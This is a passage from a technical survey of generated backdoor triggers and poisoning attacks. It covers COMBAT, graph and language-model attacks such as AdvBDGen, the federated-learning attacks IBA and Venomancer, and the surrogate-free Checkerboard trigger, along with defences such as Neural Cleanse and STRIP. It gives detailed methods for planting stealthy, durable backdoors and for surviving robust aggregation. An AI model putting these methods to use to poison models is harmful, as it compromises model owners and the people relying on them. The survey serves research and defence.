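Without the loss, the generator made adversarial examples, and poisoning added only 3.4 points on the first victim. Training the generator against a surrogate that was learning the poison did not prevent this, as in the linear example. With the loss, poisoning added 91 points, and the low rates on clean MobileNetV2 and VGG13 networks show that the loss also works for architectures not used to train the generator.

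The ASR on poisoned victims also rose by 3 to 5 points. This is probably because the avoidance loss penalises adversarial patterns, which, like other positive triggers, leave the victim less to learn from correctly labelled images. The generator must then rely on the surrogate's response to training. COMBAT's success therefore depends on both the avoidance loss and the alternation, and the experiments don't show how much the alternation contributes when the loss is in place.

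COMBAT can also target several labels if its generator takes the desired label as a second input. This version reached an attack success rate of 99.1% across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 92.5% clean accuracy.

#### COMBAT on small and generated datasets

In 2026, Xiang and colleagues, who designed InvLBA for generated training images, re-ran COMBAT on six small datasets. Its average ASR was 22.7% with the trigger on original images. When they added four diffusion-generated images per original and put the trigger on generated ones, the average fell to 7.9%. On the reduced ImageNet set it fell from 40.9% to 14.9%, and on Cars from 21.4% to 0.9%.

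On CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, COMBAT reached only 10.8% even before any augmentation, compared with 97.7% on the full dataset. The small number of poisoned images can't fully explain the gap, since 25 were enough for 72.3% in the original tests, though with a looser bound. In those tests, however, the generator and surrogate could train on 50,000 images. With only 1,000, the surrogate is probably a poor stand-in for the victim, which would make its feedback less useful.

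### Surrogates for graphs and language models

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the same alternation a year before COMBAT, for classifiers that label the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Its attack, UGBA, changes the labels of a few nodes and links each to a trigger of up to three fake nodes. A small generator produces the fake nodes' features and connections. The surrogate takes five training steps on the poisoned graph for every generator update, and the generator's gradient ignores how a different trigger would have altered those steps. An extra loss makes linked nodes resemble each other, because a defender can cut links between dissimilar ones. With 160 poisoned nodes in a citation graph of 169,343 papers, UGBA reached an average ASR of 96.6% across three victim architectures, compared with 75.0% for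 GTA, an earlier attack with a trained generator, and 0.7% for random fake nodes. UGBA also chooses which nodes to poison, while GTA picks them at random. The ablations remove this selection and the similarity loss, but none freezes the surrogate, so they don't measure the benefit of the alternation.

*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) trains a trigger generator for language models using feedback from two models that learn at different speeds. The generator is a language model that paraphrases a prompt, and the paraphrase itself serves as the trigger. A stronger and a weaker language model both train to tell paraphrases from originals. The generator earns a higher score when the stronger model succeeds and the weaker one fails, and also for keeping the prompt's meaning. This scoring sets both a lower and an upper limit on how easy a trigger is to learn. Without the weaker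 model, the generator tends to insert the same phrase everywhere, which is easy to learn but also easy to find. Because text doesn't allow small continuous changes as pixels do, the generator learns from rankings of its outputs instead of gradients passed through the prompt.

### Federated learning: feedback from the real model

A malicious client in federated learning receives the shared model itself, so it doesn't need a surrogate to approximate the target. The shared model's feedback also reflects whatever backdoor the client's earlier updates have planted in it.

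But the attacker has only weak control over training. Under the simplest rule, the server averages the updates it receives. If it averages ten per round and one malicious client takes part in every tenth round, the attacker supplies one update in a hundred. The other 99 carry no backdoor and tend to dilute the attacker's.

The feedback also goes out of date. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) observes that the best trigger changes as the shared model changes, so it re-optimises the trigger during training.

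#### IBA: first the trigger, then the backdoor

*IBA* (Irreversible Backdoor Attack; Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two tasks in time. In the first phase, the malicious client trains its local model honestly and sends the server a clean update. It also uses that local model to train a generator, which can change any pixel by up to a loose limit of 0.3, until the trigger works on 85% of local images. The model has learned no backdoor at this stage, so the generator is making adversarial examples.

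In the second phase, the client trains its local model on clean and triggered images with equal weight and sends the poisoned update. The bound shrinks gradually to 0.05, or about 13 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every 20 to 50 rounds, the client retrains the generator against the current model, which by then carries part of the backdoor. The generator's training signal therefore shifts from a clean model's weaknesses toward patterns the shared model has already started to learn.

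The attack worked with a single malicious client that took part in every tenth round. With plain averaging, the attack success rate (ASR) was 87.1% on CIFAR-10, 99.1% on MNIST and 94.2% on TinyImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

The paper reports an attack success rate of 9.5% for a CIFAR-10 model trained without an attack, apparently as a clean-model control, but doesn't state which trigger produced it. The first phase ends only when the generator fools a local model trained without poisoning on 85% of images, so 9.5% would be surprisingly low for a trained generator, even with the tighter final bound. The 9.5% figure is close to the 10% that a model would score with no trigger, if the test included images from the target class.

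#### Venomancer: a label chosen at test time

*Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with IBA, lets the attacker choose the target label after training. Its generator takes an image and a label and returns a pattern for that pair. Each malicious client trains the generator with the local model fixed, then trains the local model with the generator fixed. At the end of each round, all the malicious clients continue from the generator with the highest local success rate. The paper's text describes five passes of generator training followed by training of the local model, but its printed algorithm switches between the two on every batch. The difference matters because Qiao and colleagues found that alternating updates made their own federated attack unstable.

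Venomancer sets no hard limit on the trigger. It keeps the triggered image similar to the original with a visual loss, the cosine distance between the two. In most experiments, this loss has 99 times the weight of the attack loss. Cosine distance ignores overall scale, so doubling the brightness of every pixel would not increase this loss. Nguyen and colleagues show example images that look unchanged, but they did not test them with viewers.

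After 900 rounds, the ASR was 100% on MNIST, 96.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The team stresses that the attacker controls only 2% of the clients. In the default set-up, however, both malicious clients are among the ten that take part in every round, so they supply a fifth of all updates. If clients were selected at random, these two would supply 2% on average. In a further test, they attacked in only one round out of ten, which also comes to 2% of updates, and the ASR was still between 91.0% and 98.5%.

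Clean accuracy fell further as the number of attackers grew. On CIFAR-10, it was 75.7% with one malicious client per round, 71.3% with two and 70.0% with five.

The comparisons with other attacks are weak evidence of the value of feedback. One was a version of A3FL, which optimises a single patch against the shared model. To adapt it, the team gave each poisoned image a random target label. A single patch can't indicate which of ten labels the attacker wants, so its ASR of under 10% is expected. The other attack used ten hand-made patterns, one per class, without feedback. At a blending strength of 0.1% in training, its ASR stayed below 10%. At strengths of 1.5% and 2%, its ASR peaked at about 55% and 57%, then dropped to about 40% and 37%, so even faint hand-made triggers had some effect on the shared model.

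#### Aggregation rules

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that limits suspicious updates. Norm clipping shrinks any update that is too large. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum keeps several. The robust learning rate (RLR) reverses the update to any weight where too few clients agree on the direction.

The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10. In the third column, the IBA client also keeps its local model close to the shared one, so that its update looks ordinary. The IBA and Venomancer figures aren't directly comparable, because IBA used one malicious client in every tenth round and Venomancer used four out of 20 clients in every round.

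| Rule | IBA | IBA, kept close | Venomancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.6% | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Norm clipping | 95.1% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.5% | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| Krum | 27.1% | 50.3% | 86.4% |
| RLR | 63.9% | 65.1% | 71.6% |

Norm clipping made both attacks stronger, possibly because it also shrinks the honest updates that would have diluted the backdoor. Krum was the most effective rule against IBA. Nguyen and colleagues explain that Krum replaces the shared model with a single client's version in each round, so the model changes abruptly and the generator can't easily adapt to it. If so, Krum works partly by disrupting the attacker's feedback. It hardly affected Venomancer, whose four attackers were present in every round and may have sent updates similar enough for Krum to select one.

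RLR made both attacks less successful, but its effect on clean accuracy varied widely. In the IBA tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. On MNIST, it cut IBA's success to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell from almost 100% to 90.9%. In the Venomancer tests, clean accuracy fell from 68.5% to 56.6% with RLR and to 54.8% with Krum. A rule that adds random noise to the updates cut Venomancer's success to 10.7%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 10.3%, which made the model useless.

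#### After the attacker leaves

To make the backdoor last, the malicious client in IBA also finds the weights that ordinary training changes least and stores the backdoor mainly there, where honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. The experiments compared IBA with the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits a fixed patch among four malicious clients. Both attacks stopped at round 200 on MNIST and round 400 on CIFAR-10, while honest training continued.

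| Dataset and attack | ASR when the attack stops | 100 rounds later | 250 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IBA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| MNIST, DBA | 99.7% | 91.4% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 87.5% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DBA | 69.6% | 63.6% | 42.6% |

The difference is large but has at least three possible causes. The choice of weights may protect the backdoor, the learned trigger may be easier for the model to retain, or the trigger may work as an adversarial example. In the last case, honest training would have little to erase, because ordinary models keep such weaknesses. Testing the trigger on a clean model would separate the third cause from the others. Venomancer's malicious clients took part until the end of training, so its experiments do not measure persistence.

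Honest clients can also shorten a backdoor's lifespan without knowing it exists. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) varied weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights toward zero. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 on the honest clients cut a baseline backdoor's lifespan by 70% and changed main-task accuracy by at most about two points. The paper reports that its findings generally carry over to IBA, so how long IBA's "irreversible" backdoor lasts depends partly on the settings of clients the attacker doesn't control.

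#### Independent benchmarks

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) question how realistic these attacks are. Three of the four had also worked on IBA. A client that trains its generator to a fixed success rate may delay the whole round, and several malicious clients have to coordinate to keep their triggers consistent. Dao and colleagues also found an error in A3FL's official code, which let the pixel values of poisoned images range from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Correcting the error significantly weakened the attack, so some of the success that A3FL had apparently gained from the shared model's feedback came from triggers that could not exist in a real image.

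*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested six backdoor attacks, including IBA and A3FL, in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models with their neighbours without a server. By default, 15% of the clients were malicious and poisoned a quarter of their own data. At that share, both the defences designed for this setting and those adapted from ordinary federated learning failed, especially when the clients' data differed. The paper reports the highest ASR among the honest clients, so the typical client may have been less affected.

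## Triggers designed without the target model, 2022–2026

Training a surrogate model on poisoned data takes a lot of computation, and the surrogate may still be a poor substitute for the target model. Some attacks avoid using one. Salem and colleagues did this in 2020, but their random patches were easy to see and the patched images had wrong labels. The later attacks work under tighter limits, such as using only faint noise, leaving the training images unaltered or keeping the labels correct.

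### A generator taught by an untrained network

Deep Confuse, the 2019 attack that adds class-coded noise to every training image, trained 500 classifiers to get its feedback. In *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022) replaced them all with a single network that had never been trained. Their generator, ShortcutGen, changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 and minimises

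$$\min_\xi \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_{\text{init}}(x + g_\xi(x)),\, y\big)$$

where $f_{\text{init}}$ is a classifier with random weights that stay fixed. The label $y$ is the correct one, so the noise makes each image easier to classify. As with Deep Confuse, the victim learns to rely on the noise and fails on clean images, which lack it.

Noise made with a well-trained classifier in the same role lowered the victim's accuracy by only 2%. Van Vlijmen and colleagues suspect that a trained classifier leads the generator to strengthen real features of the class, which remain useful on clean images. An untrained network's outputs have almost no relation to what an image shows, so the generator can lower the loss only if it identifies the class on its own and adds a pattern that pushes the random outputs toward that label. An untrained network also resembles the victim at the start of training, so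 the victim should learn such patterns early.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 60 passes through the data, and its highest accuracy during training. The augmented version trains the generator on randomly altered copies of the images. The last row combines the noise from both versions.

| Attack | Time to train the generator | Final accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
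| None | – | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Deep Confuse | 10 days | 13.3% | 32.6% |
| ShortcutGen | 2 hours | 10.5% | 61.0% |
| ShortcutGen, augmented | 2.5 hours | 36.0% | 39.2% |
| Combined | 4.5 hours | 6.4% | 41.0% |

Measured by the victim's final accuracy, Deep Confuse gained nothing from its trained classifiers that a random network couldn't provide. But an owner with some clean images can stop training when accuracy peaks, and Deep Confuse lowered that peak more than the other attacks did. On four other victim architectures, the combined noise also led to a lower final accuracy than Deep Confuse, while Deep Confuse led to a lower peak. Deep Confuse's noise works at every stage of training, possibly because its feedback came from every stage of a classifier's training.

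Only part of this reasoning applies to backdoors. A pattern that is easy to learn helps both kinds of attack, but in ShortcutGen every training image has the noise and no test image does, so the noise never has to override an image's real features. A backdoor trigger appears in only a few training images, and at test time it has to outweigh the real features of another class. ShortcutGen's generator also infers the class from the image, so it would add the "dog" pattern to an image of a dog, never the "bird" pattern. To make a backdoor, an attacker would have to give the generator the target label as an input. Van Vlijmen and colleagues tested only whether the noise lowered accuracy.

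### A trigger that is already in the data

An attacker working as an outside annotator can change labels but not images, and so needs a trigger that some of the images already contain, such as an unusual background colour. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a GAN to find such a trigger, an attack they call Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB).

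GCB trains three networks together. The generator $G$ redraws an image $x$ according to a switch $c$, which is 0 for "no trigger" and 1 for "trigger". The discriminator $D$ separates real images from redrawn ones. The recognition network $Q$, borrowed from an earlier design called InfoGAN, tries to recover the switch from the redrawn image $\hat{x}$. All three also receive the image's true label $y$. The objective is

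$$\min_{G,\,Q}\, \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(\hat{x},y))] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \hat{x}, y)]$$

Xu and colleagues want the trigger to have three properties:

- **Existence.** Real images must contain the trigger, or relabelling them couldn't teach it. The first two terms, the usual GAN loss, push the redrawn images toward the distribution of real ones.
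- **Separability.** Images with and without the trigger must be easy to tell apart, so that the victim can learn from very few examples. The last term, the information loss, is low when $Q$ recovers the switch.
- **Irrelevance.** The trigger must not overlap with the features that identify a class, or clean accuracy would suffer. No separate loss enforces this. Because the switch is independent of the label and every network already has the label, the design encourages $G$ to express the switch through variation within a class.

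After this training, $Q$ scores the real images outside the target class, and the attacker gives the target label to those it rates most like $c = 1$. At test time, $G$ redraws the attacker's image with $c = 1$. The attacker must also supply the image's true class for this step.

The published procedure contains no pretrained classifier, no surrogate and no access to the victim. $G$ does learn from two classifiers, but one judges realism and the other reads the switch, and neither learns the victim's task. A bound in the extended version of the paper explains why this can be enough:

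$$\text{ASR} \ge 1 - \delta - \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of images like the relabelled ones that the victim fails to give the target label, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the distribution of the redrawn images is from that of the relabelled ones. If both are 3%, the attack succeeds at least 94% of the time. The attacker can reduce $\varepsilon$ without a classifier like the victim's. Separability is only a proxy for a small $\delta$, because $\delta$ depends on the victim's training.

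On CIFAR-10, GCB reached an ASR of 97.9% with 0.5% poison and lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. In the extended version, the poison rate is calculated over the nine source classes, so 0.5% is 225 relabelled images. The ablation table in that version gives an ASR of 100% at the same poison rate. In the conference version, Xu and colleagues report an average ASR of 92.1% over six datasets at 0.5% poison, with a loss of 0.6 points of clean accuracy. A baseline that also changed only labels reached an ASR of 50.9% with 10% poison and lost 8.6 points. Some loss is expected because ordinary test images also contain the trigger. If the victim model has learned to mislabel the 0.5% of images with the strongest trigger, it will mislabel a similar share of clean test images.

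The comparison of GCB with FLIP, an earlier attack that uses a surrogate to choose its false labels, suggests that a surrogate's feedback can make an attack depend on one architecture. At a 3% poisoning rate, FLIP succeeded 86.3% of the time on an architecture close to its surrogate and 3.4% of the time on a vision transformer. GCB succeeded 100% of the time on both at a 1% poisoning rate.

The ablations show what each part contributes on CIFAR-10 at 0.5% poison:

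| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 100% |
| Without the label as an input | 93.1% |
| Without the information loss (relabelling the darkest images) | 11.4% |
| Without the discriminator (with a limit on pixel changes) | 4.1% |

Without the discriminator, $G$ apparently learned to exploit $Q$ with patterns that had no effect on the victim model. The same problem occurs with frozen surrogates when a generator adapts to one network's quirks. Removing the label lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly, but the generator then tended to turn every input into nearly the same image. A new model trained on those images with their correct labels reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for images from the full method. The trigger had erased the original image content, which ASR does not measure.

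That check trains a new model on redrawn images, so it isn't a clean-model control, which would measure how often an ordinary classifier misclassifies such images. GCB also sets no limit on how much a pixel may change at test time, and its triggers are mostly colour changes. Its success therefore can't be compared directly with that of faint triggers.

### Trigger direction and size

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) offers a general reason why a trigger might need no feedback. It studies an attacker who adds the same pattern $\eta$ to a random share of the training data and gives those examples the target label. Where triggered and clean examples look alike, the classifier gets contradictory labels and must be wrong about some of them. The best trigger of a given length therefore moves examples in the direction in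 which clean data vary least, since even a small step in that direction takes them away from the clean data.

Their simulation uses two clouds of points in a plane. Class 1 is centred at $(-3, 0)$ and class 0, the target, at $(3, 0)$. Both have a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The attacker shifts 20% of all examples by $\eta$ and labels them 0. What matters is the trigger's length relative to the spread of the data:

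$$D^2 = \eta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \eta = \frac{\eta_1^2}{3} + \frac{\eta_2^2}{0.5}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, here with the two variances on its diagonal. Clean class-1 examples make up 40% of the training set and triggered ones 10%. At the centre of the triggered class-1 cloud, the two densities are in the ratio $0.4\, e^{-D^2/2}$ to $0.1$. Leaving aside the distant class-0 cloud, the target label wins there if $D^2$ exceeds $2 \ln 4$, or about 2.8.

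The table shows this calculation for whole clouds, including class 0, and for a classifier that has learned the exact probabilities. The horizontal trigger is directed away from class 0, at 0° in Wang and colleagues' set-up, and the vertical trigger is at 90°.

| Trigger | Length | $D^2$ | Triggered class-1 examples labelled 0 | Clean class-1 examples labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1 | 0.33 | 3% | 6% |
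| Horizontal | 3 | 3 | 53% | 13% |
| Vertical | 1 | 2 | 44% | 10% |
| Vertical | 3 | 18 | 97% | 5% |

Without poison, the classifier would label 4% of clean class-1 examples as class 0, and at most 4% of triggered ones. The short vertical trigger works almost as well as a horizontal one three times as long. Turning the long trigger from horizontal to vertical raises its success from 53% to 97% and removes most of the damage to clean accuracy. The attacker needs to know only how the data are spread. In the simulation itself, which used 100 training examples, errors on triggered data were also lowest for vertical triggers and fell as the trigger got longer.

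For Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, Wang and colleagues prove that the required trigger length grows with the square root of $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction is enough. Photographs barely vary in many directions because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which would explain why very faint triggers can work.

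The theory covers only one fixed trigger, wrong labels and a poison share that stays constant as the data grow, and it doesn't settle what happens at very small shares. The evidence from real images is mixed. On CIFAR-10, a brighter patch did work better, with the ASR rising from 87% to 99% as its pixel value went from 15 to 30 out of 255. Wang and colleagues also found that WaNet and two adaptive attacks change low-variance dimensions more than a BadNets patch does, and took this as confirmation. But in the *DSA* comparison at 0.5% poison, the BadNets patch beat one of those adaptive attacks, Adaptive-Blend.

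Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, confirm the best direction for a linear classifier with a squared loss but qualify the advice to use a strong trigger. They vary the trigger's strength $\alpha$ in the training data while the test trigger stays the same. The weight the classifier learns along the trigger is then approximately

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

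with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $C$. If all three are 1, strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. Beyond the peak, the poisoned examples are so easy that a small weight is enough to fit them, and a fixed test trigger gains less from it. If the attacker strengthens the test trigger too, the push on the score is $\alpha\, h(\alpha)$, or 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and keeps growing. This fits with the finding of Wang and colleagues, who use the same trigger in training and testing. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison.

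### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

*Checkerboard*, a paper from 2026, turns the idea about direction into a clean-label attack. It looks for the pattern $\delta$, with values between −1 and 1, that best separates clean images $x$ from triggered ones $x + \alpha\delta$. As its measure it takes the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the sum of the two variances, along whichever direction makes this ratio largest. The result is

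$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

which is half of $D^2$ from the two-cloud example. To maximise it, the attacker would need $\Sigma^{-1}$, and estimating that takes many images. The paper replaces it with two assumptions. The pattern is the same in all three colour channels, so it changes only brightness, and neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. If $g_i$ is the pattern's value at pixel $i$, the objective becomes

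$$\max_{g_i \in [-1,1]} \;\; \lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

with positive constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The first sum includes each pair of horizontal or vertical neighbours. No pair can contribute more than 4, which takes a +1 next to a −1, and no pixel can contribute more than 1 to the second sum. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere at once:

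$$g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$$

for the pixel in row $u$ and column $v$. On an image of two by two pixels, it scores $16\lambda + 4\beta$, stripes score $8\lambda + 4\beta$ and a uniform change $4\beta$. Only the checkerboard and its negative reach the maximum, whatever the two constants are. The attacker adds the pattern at a strength of, say, 10 out of 255 to a few target-class images and leaves the labels alone. The design needs no images, no surrogate and no search.

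The formula maximises separation, not attack success. A test with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, all at a strength of 10/255, shows how far the two agree:

| Pattern | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Random black and white pixels | 4.2% |
| Pattern fitted to the measured covariance, colours free | 10.2% |
| The same, brightness only | 93.5% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.4% |
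| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.0% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel blocks | 33.9% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The pattern fitted with free colours follows the low-variance theory most closely but barely works, while the same method reaches an ASR of 93.5% when the colour channels share one pattern. The theory explains why fine alternation works but not why faint colour patterns have little effect on the victim, and restricting the pattern to brightness is a separate design choice. The paper's analysis also scores the two kinds of stripes equally on a square image, but their ASRs differ by 26 points. How well the victim learns a trigger depends on more than the covariance of the data, and feedback from a surrogate could in principle reveal what else matters.

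### How Checkerboard compares with optimised triggers

*Checkerboard* compares its trigger with earlier clean-label attacks, including COMBAT. All the attacks poison the same number of images and change each pixel by at most 10/255 on the first three datasets and 16/255 on 100 classes of ImageNet. The victim model is a ResNet-18, and the trigger has the same strength in training and testing.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 images | CIFAR-100, 50 images | CelebA, 20 images | ImageNet, 520 images |
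|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.6% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Invisible Poison | 0.6% | 9.0% | 29.1% | 0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | 10.2% | 8.0% | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| COMBAT | 6.1% | 4.8% | 36.5% | 57.7% |
| Checkerboard | 95.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Checkerboard trigger, clean model | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row, the clean-model control, shows that the checkerboard barely affects an unpoisoned model, so almost all of its success comes from the backdoor. Even a single poisoned CIFAR-10 image gave an ASR of 74.4%. Making the poison took less than 0.1 seconds, whereas COMBAT took more than a day on the ImageNet classes.

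The test favours the optimised attacks in one respect, because those that use a surrogate got one with the victim's architecture. The amount of poison favours Checkerboard, since twenty images are only 0.04% of CIFAR-10 and COMBAT's main experiments used 5%. *Checkerboard* also reports a comparison with 500 poisoned images and each rival at its published settings. There, COMBAT reached 92.2%, the attack by Yu and colleagues 93.1% and Checkerboard 100%, so Checkerboard's lead over COMBAT shrank from about 90 points to 8. The triggers weren't equally visible in that test, since Checkerboard used a strength of 16/255. SIG, a hand-designed wave pattern that, like Checkerboard, uses no classifier, reached 92.5%.

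The number of poisoned images also matters on ImageNet. With 460 poisoned images instead of 520, Checkerboard's ASR was 59.2%, about the same as COMBAT's 57.7% with 520. Although 520 images are only 0.4% of that training set, they are 40% of the target class.

Triggers with the same bound on each pixel can also differ in visibility. Checkerboard makes the largest total change the bound allows, changing every pixel by the full amount except those already near black or white. COMBAT's loss penalises large patterns, and its triggers leave out the finest detail. Without a test on human viewers, it isn't clear which trigger people would notice first.

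The trigger's strength in training mattered less than its strength at test time, which is broadly consistent with the analysis by Flynn and colleagues. With a test trigger of 10/255 on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 95.9% after training at 4/255 and 95.7% after training at 10/255. A stronger training trigger still helped on the ImageNet classes, where raising it from 12/255 to 16/255 increased the ASR from 89.2% to 98.1% with a test trigger of 24/255.

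Checkerboard does worse on transformers. With 20 poisoned images, its ASR on two small transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was 50.2% and 35.8%. With 100 images, it rose to 76.1% and 53.6%. One attack in the paper, the attribute trigger of Zhu and colleagues, beat Checkerboard on the ImageNet classes by 93.4% to 83.8%, but it edits the content of the picture and has no comparable bound.

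The case for optimised triggers is stronger when the attacker can't use fine detail. A moderate blur cut Checkerboard's ASR to nearly zero on CIFAR-10. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, where every trigger had to be smooth, the pattern computed on a classifier beat those made without one. The conditional version of COMBAT can also make triggers that indicate which of several labels the attacker wants, which a single checkerboard can't do. An experiment could isolate the effect of feedback by starting COMBAT's generator from the checkerboard pattern, holding the bound and the number of poisoned images fixed, and measuring how much feedback from the surrogate improves the trigger.

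## Detecting and removing generated triggers, 2019–2026

Most defences against backdoors rely on some property of the fixed patch, which looks the same on every image, covers a small area, and works regardless of what the image shows. A generated trigger can lack any of these properties, but so can a random one. So if a defence fails against a generated trigger, that doesn't show that feedback from the target model helped the attacker.

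### Trigger inversion

Someone who receives a finished model can search it for a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut, because it takes a much smaller change to move every image into the target class than into any other class. For each label $t$, the defender looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that solve

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \sum_x L\big(f_\theta((1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\, \|m\|_1$$

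The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and the last term keeps the sum of these values small. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of clean images. This method, called trigger inversion, uses the gradient of the model's loss, as an attacker's generator does.

The defender then checks whether one label has an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 15, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84. Their median is 71, and the median distance from it is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 8.9. The smallest mask is 56 below the median, so its anomaly index is 56 / 8.9, or 6.3. The method flags small masks with an index above 2.

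In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. The recovered triggers differed from the originals. In one model, a mask less than a tenth the size of the original trigger was enough to activate the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern works on all images and that most labels have no backdoor. BaN and c-BaN, the patch generators trained jointly with the victim, break both assumptions. Salem and colleagues planted a backdoor for every label, and Neural Cleanse classified all the backdoored models as clean. Some had a lower anomaly index than the clean model. In the example above, if all ten masks had sizes between 12 and 18, none would stand out.

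Ten hand-made patches, one for each label, would cause the same problem, and Random Backdoor also passed the test without a generator, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of feedback. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack is a better test of the single-pattern assumption because it has only one target label. Their ablation showed that Neural Cleanse easily detects the attack when its triggers are reusable.

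### Checking each input

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check the images that reach a model in use. Their system blends each incoming image with $N$ clean ones, typically 100, and calculates the average entropy of the model's answers:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_i p_{n,i} \log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Here $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th blend. Blending usually makes the model uncertain. If it divides its probability equally among four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. A trigger that survives blending keeps the model confident. If the model gives 99% to the target label and 1% to another class, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. STRIP therefore rejects images whose blends have low entropy. The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, for example by choosing a value that rejects 1% of them.

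At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of MNIST images with a square trigger and none of the triggered images in the main CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tests. It also worked against faint patches and against ten patches that each targeted a different label. In one test, ten blends per image were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction.

STRIP depends on the trigger working on any picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger restricted to certain source classes may evade STRIP, and they exclude such triggers from their threat model. Input-aware triggers should be even harder to detect, because each is meant for one picture and STRIP's blending changes that picture.

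c-BaN's patches do work on any picture. For the STRIP test, Salem and colleagues trained c-BaN models with patches at half strength, and on MNIST they placed the patches over the digit instead of in the empty corners. Even then, only some target labels gave triggered images an entropy that overlapped with that of clean ones. They show histograms for the best of these labels but give no detection rates. c-BaN can also draw many patches for the same image, so an attacker could keep trying until one passes. A low miss rate per image offers less protection if the system doesn't limit repeated attempts.

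*Februus* (2019) describes a defence that cleans every input without first deciding whether it is suspicious. A heat map shows which part of the image most influences the model's answer. If that influence is strong enough, the system cuts the region out, and a GAN fills the gap before the image goes to the classifier. In the paper's tests, the attack success rate fell from 100% to almost zero.

Salem and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10 against their dynamic triggers, all of which had an ASR of about 100% without it:

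| Trigger | Feedback from the victim | ASR with Februus |
|---|---|---|
| Static patch | No | 0.25% |
| Random Backdoor | No | 80.5% |
| BaN | Yes | 81.7% |
| c-BaN | Yes | 72% |

Random patches survived the defenses almost as well as BaN's patches and better than c-BaN's, so varying the trigger helped the attackers, but feedback from the target model had no clear benefit.

It is unclear why varying the trigger helped so much. The patches are still compact, and heat maps by Salem and colleagues show that the models focus mainly on them. Februus uses a task-dependent threshold to decide what to remove, and a threshold that suits a static patch may not suit one that varies. Februus's assumption that there is a compact region to cut out fails more clearly for triggers spread over the whole image, such as LIRA's faint patterns.

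### A classifier that recognises backdoored models

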